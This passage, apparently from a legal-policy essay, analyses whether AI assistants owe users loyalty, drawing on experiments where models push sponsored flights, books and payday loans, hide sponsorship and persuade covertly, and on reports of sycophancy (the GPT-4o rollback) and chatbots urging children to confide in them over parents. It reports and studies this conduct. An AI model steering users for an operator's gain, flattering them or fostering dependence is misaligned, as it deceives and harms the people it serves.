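A fuller notice would change the result. The assistant might tell her that the airline pays the company $135 if she books, and that a comparable flight costs $600 and earns the company no commission. If she still chooses the $1,350 flight, perhaps because she collects that airline's points, she has consented and the company may keep its commission. Few travellers would make that choice, which is good reason to think the missing facts were material.

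The company could also remove the conflict by charging every airline the same flat fee of $20 per booking. It would then have no financial reason to prefer either flight, although it would still need her agreement to the fee. Charging every airline the same percentage would not work, because 10% is $135 on the $1,350 flight but only $60 on the $600 flight.

The result also changes if the assistant is an airline's sales chatbot and presents itself as one, because the airline then owes her no loyalty.

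### What models do when the operator has sponsors

Wu and colleagues gave 23 models from seven families nearly the same choice. In each trial, a traveller needed to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had two flights to choose from. One, from a sponsoring airline, cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other, from a different airline, cost between $500 and $699. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour sponsors but did not require it to, so a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying. The researchers chose the sponsors at random so that a model's bias toward a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of traveller.

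Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the newer ones, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen-3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Rewording the system prompt made no significant difference, but the wording of the user's request can matter a great deal, as the title of a replication, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), suggests. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the individual rates may not hold for their successors.

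The researchers then tried to separate the user's loss from the operator's gain. They told the models how much money the user had, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the operator would earn (1%, 10% or 20%). They fitted the answers to this equation:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The prices of the sponsored and other flights are cₛ and cₙ, the user's wealth is w, and the commission rate is r. The model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight is α, while β and γ measure how much it responds to the user's cost and the operator's commission. With flights at $1,350 and $600, the user's term is −0.15β for someone with $5,000 but only about −0.004β for someone with $200,000. (The researchers rescaled both terms before fitting, to make them comparable.)

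Most models had a fairly high α and responded to the user's cost. They responded less consistently to the commission, perhaps partly because models that already recommend the sponsor most of the time have little room to do so more often. It is hard to describe the models as bribed, because the operator's request to favour sponsors seems to have mattered more than the amount the operator stood to earn.

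When the researchers added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, though often without stopping altogether. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. An operator that adds such an instruction therefore still has to check that it works. Wu and colleagues conclude that websites, as well as model developers, should be accountable for what their chatbots do.

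### Richer and poorer travellers

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of apparently wealthy users and 48.6% of apparently poorer ones. The gap was 62 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 points for Claude 4.5 Opus. Gemini 3 Pro also had a large gap, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for that model, including a rate of 74% for wealthy users and rates from 0% to 27% for poorer ones.

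Wealth may not explain the whole gap. The wealthy travellers, such as neurosurgeons and senior attorneys, were mostly going on holiday, to a concert or to see friends. The poorer ones, such as fast-food and warehouse workers, were mostly dealing with something urgent, like a relative whose care had fallen through. A model might steer people less in an emergency, whatever they earn. But most models also responded to wealth when the researchers stated it as a number, so wealth probably accounts for part of the gap.

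Sparing poorer users does not excuse favouring the sponsor with richer ones, just as a solicitor may not take secret commissions from rich clients on the grounds that they can afford it. The assistant would also be using what the user had revealed about herself to decide how far to favour the sponsor. Even when users had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the sponsored one in about 21% of trials.

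### What the models left out

In a second experiment, the traveller had already chosen the cheaper airline and asked the assistant to book it. Every model brought up the sponsored flight in at least some trials. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in every trial, and GPT-5.1 in more than 90% of trials when it reasoned first.

When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The figure was 89% for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. They left out the price much less often, about 21% of the time, and the models that did so most were mostly older or weaker. Using another language model to judge the answers, the researchers found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops.

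The system prompt did not tell the models whether to hide or reveal the sponsorship, so an operator can end up with undisclosed advertising without asking the models to conceal anything. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it also almost never revealed that the airline was a sponsor. An operator that wants disclosure should require it in the prompt or, better, display it outside the model's text.

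The last experiment involved a more harmful product, payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high cost. The users were short of money for things like rent or a relative's insulin. The system prompt named two payday lenders and instructed the model to promote them only when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1% of trials, but the other nine models tested did so in at least 60%. An instruction to put the user first is therefore weak evidence that the assistant does so.

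### Persuading real readers

These experiments used invented travellers, so they didn't test whether real people follow such advice. Salvi and colleagues tested this with 2,012 frequent ebook readers in the United States. Each participant browsed a catalogue of real Kindle titles and picked one, expecting to receive it afterwards. (The researchers later found they could not deliver the books, so they paid participants the price instead.) The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

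One group used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models. The simplest version of the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. A second version was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled them "Sponsored". A fourth instructed the model to hide its intent.

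After choosing a book, participants could swap it for $1. The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and offered the swap again.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
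| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot did not significantly change how often sponsored books sold. Sales rose sharply when the researchers told the models to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly. Only 22.3% of people who faced open persuasion reported any bias, but those who did could usually name the right book. Concealing the persuasion made it less effective, but sponsored books still sold nearly twice as often as on the search page, and detection fell by almost half. An operator worried about its reputation might well accept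 fewer sales in return for less detection.

The models rarely lied outright. They wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the alternatives, and used superlatives and emotional language for it far more often. They also attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. These warnings and flat descriptions were the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice, ahead of any praise for the sponsored book. This is only a correlation, since the models chose when to use each technique, but it suggests that a reviewer who checked only the claims about the sponsored product would miss much of the persuasion.

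### Whether a label amounts to consent

In law, disclosure can cure a conflict of interest if it leads to fully informed consent. The labelled version of the bookshop gave ordinary advertising disclosure a fairly good chance to work, since participants received a warning at the start and saw labels throughout. Sponsored choices fell by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. The reported standard errors are also compatible with a fall of about 12 points, so the result doesn't prove that labels are useless. The researchers ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different recruits, so the comparison was not fully randomised.

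One could argue that the readers did consent. They knew the chatbot was promoting some books, saw which ones, and chose them anyway. Adults buy things from salespeople every day on the same terms. On this view, the small drop shows only that the readers didn't mind.

The other results make this harder to believe. Even with labels on the screen, the detection score was only 35.1%. And if readers had already learned everything that mattered from the labels, the debriefing should have changed few minds, yet the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points, as it did in the groups without labels. Neither result is conclusive. Someone who saw a label may not have thought of it as bias, and the debriefing presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, which might have made anyone less willing to keep their book. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the labels without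 connecting them to what the chatbot said. Some models presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The label also leaves out material facts. A reader who knows that a publisher paid for promotion may still assume that the chatbot's criticisms of the other books are unbiased. To consent, she would need to know that the chatbot's instructions affected those comments too. Ideally, the assistant would also show her what it would have recommended without the sponsor. Neither experiment tested such a notice, so we do not know whether it would work better.

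Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which advertising disclosure made people trust the AI less because it seemed less neutral. If clear disclosure reduces users' trust, a faint label is more profitable for the operator. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial objectives altogether, which is close to Aguirre and colleagues' demand that systems be designed without conflicts of interest.

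### Disloyalty without much harm

The persuaded readers did not clearly end up worse off. Sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the others. Before the debriefing, 30% to 39% of participants in each group kept their book instead of taking the dollar, and the groups did not differ significantly. People who used a chatbot were also more satisfied with the experience than people who searched. After the debriefing, most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

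A reader who had to prove a loss would therefore have a weak case. Yet the share of readers choosing a sponsored book was almost 39 percentage points higher with the persuasive chatbot than with the search page. If the shop had offered the chatbot as an impartial adviser, it would have breached its duty to every reader it advised without their informed consent, including those who would have picked the same book anyway. They all lost advice given for their benefit, which a satisfaction survey doesn't measure.

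The test for harm was also crude. Most participants preferred a single dollar to the book they had chosen, so few of them can have cared much about it, and the experiment would have missed a small loss in enjoyment. The results also do not carry over to expensive purchases. The traveller who pays $1,350 for a $600 journey has lost $750, which is clear without a survey.

The main limit of both experiments is that the researchers told the models to promote sponsors. The results show what operators could get these models to do, but not that any company has asked for it or that models favour sponsors unprompted. When the bookshop's chatbot wasn't told to persuade, it described sponsored and other books in almost indistinguishable styles.

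### Advertising in deployed assistants

Companies began putting advertisements into assistants before these experiments. According to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), the search company Perplexity started testing ads in 2024, Microsoft added them to Copilot a few months later, and ads now also appear in Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, and that it labels them as sponsored and keeps them visually separate. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers receive only aggregate figures such as views and clicks. During the test,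 OpenAI excludes sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and users it believes are under 18. Free users can turn ads off by accepting fewer daily messages. By August 11, OpenAI had launched ads in five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan. Ji and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of August 31 that put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion.

This arrangement is very different from the persuasive bookshop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. If OpenAI keeps this promise, an airline can buy space below the answer but cannot buy the recommendation. The promise also strengthens the case that OpenAI owes its users loyalty. Lange has to infer an undertaking from a product's attentive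 manner, but OpenAI has made one openly, at least about advertisers' money.

Users cannot easily check whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of its advertising. Emma Lurie and colleagues audited the ads with 91 simulated accounts and found that they appear below the response, separate from the generated text, but this placement does not show that the answers are unaffected. The audit also found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. In the flight experiment, wealthier users received more of the sponsored recommendations, so commercial pressure may not always fall on the same group.

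Separation leaves a second fiduciary problem. The American agency rules that Kolt draws on prohibit an agent from using the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes. OpenAI doesn't show users' chats to advertisers, but it does use them to choose which advertisements to show. Users can change this in their settings. If OpenAI is a fiduciary, it would need their informed consent, and a setting that few people open is weak evidence of that.

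Other companies separate advertising from answers in slightly different ways. Qiu and Mei compared official documents as of May 2026 and found that most of the advertising described in them is separate from the answer. Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answer, with an "ad voice" that explains how they relate to the conversation. Google can place ads above or below its AI Overviews and, in some markets, within them. Copilot's explanation comes closer to the persuasion in the experiments, because a sentence that ties a product to the user's own words can itself be a sales pitch. Qiu and Mei knew of no deployed system that publicly discloses an auction for places inside the generated text, although researchers have designed such auctions.

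In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic commits to keeping Claude free of advertisements, including sponsored links beside a conversation, because it wants Claude to act "unambiguously in our users' interests". According to Qiu and Mei, the commitment also rules out product placements that the user did not ask for and advertisers' influence on Claude's answers. EMARKETER's *Anthropic bets on trust over ads in AI chat* reports that the company left open the possibility of revisiting the commitment, so it may not be permanent.

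A developer's policy for its own app also doesn't guarantee how its model will behave in other companies' products. Salvi and colleagues ran their persuasive bookshop on five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which did not differ significantly from the other four. Whether such a shop's advice is loyal depends on the operator's system prompt, whether the model follows it, and whether the developer enforces its rules for operators.

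### Advertisements that only the agent sees

When an assistant uses outside tools, an advertisement can reach the model before it reaches any person. Many assistants call these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other programs. The tool's output enters the model's context as text, and the model may pass on only part of it. When a flight search marks a result as sponsored, the user learns this only if the model repeats it, and Wu and colleagues found that models often don't mention sponsorship.

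*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports a census of these tools taken in November 2026. Advertising was rare, with evidence of it on 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%) and in 52 of 122,656 packages that people can install on their own machines. These figures are a minimum, because the researchers could not test the many servers that require a login. They also identified 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents and chatbots, which suggests that sellers expect the market to grow.

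Existing advertisements are poorly labelled. Of the 6,499 that the researchers examined, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% gave none of the five kinds of information they looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the commercial relationship. Almost two thirds of the links hid their destination. On about half of the servers that returned advertisements, the tool's owner had inserted them, mostly as links that earn it a commission, so a rule that bound only advertising networks would miss many advertisements. Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard field to every paid result, which the user's app could display regardless of what the model wrote.

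An assistant's provider does not breach its duty of loyalty merely because a tool the assistant calls earns a secret commission, since the provider gains nothing from it. The provider may still have been careless in choosing the tool. This changes if the provider takes a share of the commission or chooses the tool because of it, since the provider's own interest then influences what the user sees.

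Pouryousef and colleagues review earlier experiments in which agents were less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored". They cite Davood Wadi and Yu Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) for the finding that this effect weakens when the system prompt says the agent works for a booking platform rather than the traveller. An operator could therefore make an agent more likely to choose advertised items without mentioning a sponsor.

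## Optimising an assistant for time spent

A sponsor's payment is recorded in a contract, but a provider can also have an interest that conflicts with the user's when no third party is involved. It may earn more if the user stays longer, comes back tomorrow or keeps her subscription. Engagement optimization means training or tuning an assistant to encourage this behaviour. In the flight and bookshop experiments, the researchers told the models to favour sponsors, but the usual methods of improving an assistant can make it hold a user's attention without any such instruction.

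### How engagement enters a model

Training favours highly rated answers, so what the ratings measure strongly affects how the model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight it gives each signal shapes the finished model.

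People tend to like agreement. If a man writes that he was right to shout at his sister, a reply that takes his side will probably get a higher rating than one that asks what she said. A model trained on many such ratings learns to agree even with users who are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement, flattery or validation. Lange describes it as a systematic result of training on human feedback, whatever the developer's revenue model. A charity's assistant could flatter its users too, so flattery alone does not prove a conflict of interest.

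Engagement can also influence an assistant when the company chooses which version to release. In an A/B test, the company gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Suppose it tests five versions that differ slightly in warmth and keeps the one with the highest retention, the share of users who come back. It then builds five variants of that version and repeats the test. After a few rounds, the assistant may be much warmer than anyone planned, even if no engineer asked for warmth, the system prompt doesn't mention it, and the company doesn't know why users came back.

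A company can also increase time spent through the features around the model. An assistant that remembers a user's divorce is more useful in the next conversation, but also harder to leave for a rival without that memory. A persona can be brisk or affectionate. A question at the end of every answer makes it easier to continue than to stop. Any of these features can serve the user (a good tutor asks a lot of questions), but the company can tune them with the same A/B tests. If it adds follow-up questions because people sent more messages in a test, it still doesn't know whether they needed to send them.

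### A score with one extra term

Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit because of a scuffed wall. Reply A explains the rule, includes a short letter she can send, and ends there. Reply B explains the rule, asks how long she has lived in the flat, and offers to draft a letter once she has described the landlord. On some scale of benefit, A is worth 10 to her and takes 2 minutes. B is worth 8, because she gets much the same letter with more effort, and it takes 6 minutes. A developer that also values her time in the app might score the replies like this:

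score = benefit + w × time

Here w is the weight the developer gives to each minute.

| w | Score of reply A | Score of reply B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 12 | 14 |

B scores higher than A when 8 + 6w is greater than 10 + 2w, which means when w exceeds 0.5. Training then makes replies like B more common. Someone who read only B would find it accurate, polite and relevant, and would have to see A to notice that the tenant had lost anything.

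The longer reply scores higher once w exceeds the benefit lost divided by the minutes gained, which here is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5. If B were worth 9.9 to the tenant instead of 8, a weight of just over 0.025 would be enough. A small weight therefore changes the close decisions first, and reviewers are least likely to question those. The extra time is not a fault when the longer reply helps the tenant more. If B were worth 11 because the follow-up question uncovered a stronger claim against the landlord, it would rightly score higher even with w at zero.

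No developer can measure benefit this precisely. Nor does a developer need to set w explicitly, because choosing versions by retention gives retention some weight, whatever the training score contains. The benefit term can also drift as users' preferences change. Lange cites *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) for the point that maximising engagement creates an incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. If the tenant comes to enjoy long exchanges about her landlord, she may rate replies like B more highly, even though her problem still takes three times as long to solve.

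### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case involves GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial individually, but it initially concluded that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

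Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in *The New York Times*. Four employees told them that people in the test preferred the responses of a new version of ChatGPT and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version was too eager to keep the conversation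 going and to validate the user, but OpenAI gave more weight to the performance figures.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

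The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. It restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report Sam Altman had also counted among the overly sycophantic updates. OpenAI did not want to go further back and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. In August it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating.

The episode is good evidence that training on users' approval can make an assistant more sycophantic, since the company concluded this about its own product, but it doesn't isolate the cause because the update changed several things at once. Lange cites *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2024) among the research that ties sycophancy to this kind of training more generally. OpenAI's account makes this look like a measurement failure, but in the newspaper's account it was also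 a decision, since employees had described the problem and the company had figures on users returning daily that favoured release.

### Why people return to flattery

The testers' reaction was not limited to one model. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in the journal *Science*, compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Reddit users are unusual judges, but the paper reports that the result held up with other human judges.

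They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The model endorsed what some of them had done, about as readily as leading commercial assistants do, and disapproved of what the rest had done. People who received endorsement rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who met disapproval, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

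Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality across the experiments. In both the live chat and one of the experiments with invented disputes, they were 13% more likely to say they would return to the model with similar questions. Flattery therefore raised both measures, which a company can easily collect, while reducing what most people would count as the benefit of advice.

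Making an assistant sound less friendly would probably not solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies from warm to machine-like, and this did not significantly change how participants judged the conflict. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it, but the reply influenced them just as much. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain more of the effect than the compliments do.

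The 13% figure for return visits is based on what participants said they intended after a single session, and nobody checked whether they came back. The study also had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the 13% may therefore reflect annoyance at a critical model rather than attraction to a flattering one. OpenAI's A/B test reportedly recorded actual returns, which partly addresses the first problem, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no numbers.

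Cheng and colleagues also argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy, since it encourages use. The April rollback is some evidence against the strongest version of this claim. OpenAI's most vocal users hated the flattery, and the company withdrew the update within days. Flattery that fewer people notice would not provoke the same complaints, so the argument is more convincing for moderate sycophancy than for blatant sycophancy.

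### Minutes, return visits and revenue

Companies often say that they do not optimise for time spent, and this can be true without removing the conflict. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each reply costs the provider one cent in computing. A subscriber who gets 200 replies costs $2 to serve, and one who gets 1,000 costs $10. The provider makes more from the first, as long as she renews, so it has a financial reason to bring her back next month but not to keep her talking tonight. If it included minutes in the scoring formula, it would give them a negative weight.

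Advertising lets a company earn more from longer conversations, because they have room for more ads. Without ads, a free user's extra messages only add to the company's costs, unless the habit leads her to subscribe. The same company can therefore want some users to finish quickly and others to keep going.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says its goal is not to hold users' attention. It says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced break reminders for long sessions. But in the same post, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful, and that it expects people ChatGPT helps will subscribe long term.

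So OpenAI said it wanted users to return but was not concerned with how long they stayed. One would expect this from a business funded by flat subscriptions, as its consumer product mostly was at the time. Six months later it began testing ads in ChatGPT, which gives it more reason to care how much time users who see them spend there. Anthropic's commitment to keep ads out of Claude avoids that incentive, but the company still benefits when subscribers renew.

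The targets made public since then are also for numbers of users rather than time spent. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also aimed for one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and missed.

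In early December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. It also reports that OpenAI's earlier reliance on such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had significantly increased daily active users.

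None of this contradicts OpenAI's statement about time spent. A target for daily users is also ambiguous, because the number rises both when new people join and when existing users return more often. The company's claim that people return because ChatGPT is useful is weaker. In April 2025 it tested a version that reportedly brought more people back each day, then had to withdraw it for telling them what they wanted to hear. A higher return rate is therefore poor evidence of usefulness unless the company can separately check that users are better off.

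### Which metrics create a conflict

Lange judges a metric by its connection to the user's interests. If it tracks how much the user benefits, loyalty requires optimising for it. In the tenant's case, such a metric might be whether she got her deposit back. Satisfaction is an imperfect proxy for benefit, and a developer that relies on it too heavily is primarily careless. Retention and monetisation create the actual conflict of interest, because they tie the developer's decisions about the assistant to the developer's own interests.

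Lange says that carelessness about satisfaction becomes disloyalty when the developer knows the proxy is failing and leaves it alone because correcting it would reduce engagement. On his account, using the thumbs-up signal in the April update was mainly a failure of care, and OpenAI corrected it quickly. Using daily return to help choose that version is closer to a breach of loyalty. Altman's December instruction is harder to classify. Schechner and colleagues write that he thought the company had mitigated the worst effects of user feedback. If he was right, he was asking for a better proxy, but if OpenAI knew that some flattery remained and kept it to keep its daily user numbers up, it met Lange's condition for disloyalty.

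For a conflict in the strict sense, Lange sets out three responses in order. The developer must eliminate the conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise it, so that the rival interest no longer shapes its judgment. If neither is possible, it must stop the conflicted activity. A developer could eliminate its interest in retention only by changing how it earns money, perhaps by living on grants. To neutralise that interest, it would keep the subscriptions but prevent them from influencing decisions about the assistant. Lange's proposals for separate teams, independent review and written reasons are all ways of neutralising a conflict. He insists that correcting the assistant's behaviour is not enough. A company can train one version not to flatter users and still make its next decision under the same conflict.

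Lange thinks neutralising is harder for an assistant than in financial advice or medicine. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so her firm could pay her a salary instead and she could still advise in the same way. In a commercial assistant, he argues, the measure of engagement is closely tied to the target that training optimises, and current methods struggle to separate them.

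Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that even if engagement is a separate term in the training formula, setting its weight, w, to zero would not fully stop a developer from rewarding replies that bring users back. People rated sycophantic replies higher and also said they were more likely to come back for them, so training on satisfaction alone would still reward some of the same replies.

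Still, OpenAI was evidently able to reduce sycophancy to some extent, though it may have lost users by doing so. It made its default model less validating when it moved to GPT-5, and two months later the head of ChatGPT complained that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Lange's last step would therefore apply less often than his argument suggests, because a developer may be able to neutralise the conflict even if it loses users by doing so.

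### What the duty still forbids

Like the judges in *Boardman*, Lange does not require harm for a breach of loyalty. He counts the conflict of interest itself as the breach, because nobody can rely on a judgment made under one. But he also says that a developer can have commercial interests and still be loyal, as long as it does not subordinate the user's interest to its own.

These two claims are hard to reconcile. If having the interest is enough for a breach, every assistant sold by subscription is disloyal, and so is every doctor who charges by the visit. If a breach requires putting someone's interests second, it is unclear how one could occur without harm, since that usually leaves the person worse off.

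The best way to reconcile the claims is to separate having an interest from letting it count in the decision. In the tenant example with w at 0.25, Reply A still wins, so she gets the better answer and loses nothing. But the provider's interest was part of the score, and on her next question, where the replies may be closer in value, it could change which reply wins. She therefore can't rely on the assistant even when it serves her well. With w at zero and no selection by retention, the provider can charge her $20 a month and still be loyal.

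Lange's wording is sometimes more lenient. He describes the forbidden choices as those that "primarily subordinate user welfare", and elsewhere as those where the developer "exclusively" trades the user's interests against its own. A company with mixed motives could argue that neither description applies to it. In the table, benefit makes up most of reply B's score even when w is 1, so the company could say that the user's welfare came first. If the duty allowed that, it would forbid very little. The stricter reading also fits *Keech* and *Boardman* better, because honest motives made no difference in those cases.

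Doctors are a useful comparison because many of them also profit from return visits. The patient knows the visit costs money, so the fee is an authorised profit. Professional standards set out when a follow-up is needed, and she can ask another doctor. A doctor who books a follow-up she doesn't need is disloyal even if it does her no harm. Most of us accept the fee because we expect it not to influence the medical decision.

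A clinic could record every consultation, find out which remarks made patients book again, and train its doctors to make more of them. Its patients might be satisfied. But they have only agreed to pay for visits, not to have their doctors choose what to tell them in order to increase bookings. An assistant tuned on retention is much closer to this clinic than to an ordinary one.

On the stricter reading, a provider that owes loyalty may not reward replies for keeping users longer or bringing them back, choose between versions by how many users return, or add follow-up questions to increase the number of messages. It may charge for the service, count its subscribers and hope to keep them by being useful. It may also monitor retention to detect problems. If many people leave after an update, the company should find out why, because the assistant may have got worse.

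A company has reason to withhold retention figures from the people who choose the next version of its assistant, because they already know what the company needs and may be unable to set that aside. They could first compare versions by whether users solved their problems and by what expert testers thought, and only then learn which version brought more people back. In April 2025, OpenAI knew that testers had doubts about a new version and that users approved of it, and it went with the users' approval.

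## Encouraging users to depend on the assistant

Users also stay with an assistant if they come to feel that they cannot manage without it. The duty of loyalty is hard to apply here because clients rely on every fiduciary. Patients rely on surgeons and orphans rely on trustees, sometimes for years, and nobody blames the surgeons or trustees for it. Reliance alone therefore cannot be a breach, since users will rely on any assistant that is useful to them.

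Dependence is reliance that leaves the user less able or less willing to make decisions or cope without the assistant, or to stop using it. It can arise without disloyalty, as when a patient with kidney failure depends on a dialysis clinic. To find a breach, we have to look at how the user became dependent and what the provider stood to gain.

### When dependence is disloyal

Suppose a physiotherapist treats a man's bad back. She could teach him six exercises, after which he would need her perhaps once a year. She doesn't teach him because she earns money from his visits, so he comes every week. The treatment works and he is grateful, but he depends on her more than his back requires.

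By the same reasoning, a provider that owes users loyalty breaches that duty if it encourages dependence that it would not encourage if it earned nothing from it. This test still allows many kinds of reliance. For example, a blind user may depend on an assistant to read his mail, and a provider with no financial interest in his subscription would still want the assistant to read it well.

Marks's emphasis is much the same. In his view, a company may win its users' trust, as any good doctor does. Besides any harm, he cares about whether the company then betrays that trust.

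The test depends on a motive, and companies rarely write such motives down, so it helps to look for conduct that only makes sense if the motive is there. A provider that discourages users from taking advice elsewhere, or gets in their way when they try to leave, protects its income without helping users whom the assistant already serves well.

Courts have long been suspicious of people who cut others off from outside advice. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined an Anglican sisterhood and gave large sums to its superior. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. She later left and sued. The superior had deceived nobody and had used the money for the order's charitable work, but the English Court of Appeal thought the woman could have recovered what remained if she had sued sooner.

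Some chatbots discourage outside advice more directly. According to Government Technology, University of Washington researcher Alexis Hiniker has reviewed transcripts in which chatbots told children "you don't have to tell your parents, you can just talk to me". A model that has learned to sound like a confidant may say this without the company intending it, so such a transcript does not prove intent. The evidence of intent is much stronger if the company knew its chatbot said this and let it continue.

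A client can dismiss her solicitor, and a principal can ordinarily revoke an agent's authority, without giving a reason. An assistant's user can cancel too, but she may lose two years of conversations and everything the assistant has stored about her. Lange wants developers to let users take their history with them where the infrastructure permits, and to allow a reasonable transition period when an assistant is about to change in ways that matter to them. He derives both measures from the duty of candour, but a company that could make histories portable and refuses because that would make leaving easier also has a problem with loyalty.

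### Undue influence

Under the older English doctrine of undue influence, a court can set aside a gift or contract that one person obtained by taking advantage of another's trust. Such influence usually happens in private, so it is hard to prove. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), a case about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts, the House of Lords explained when a court may infer it. The claimant must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other person and that ordinary motives do not readily explain the transaction. The other side must then produce evidence that she decided freely. Proof that she took independent advice often helps.

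A heavy user of a companion app could probably prove that she trusted it, since months of transcripts are better evidence than most claimants have. She would have to prove it from the facts, whereas the law presumes trust between solicitor and client.

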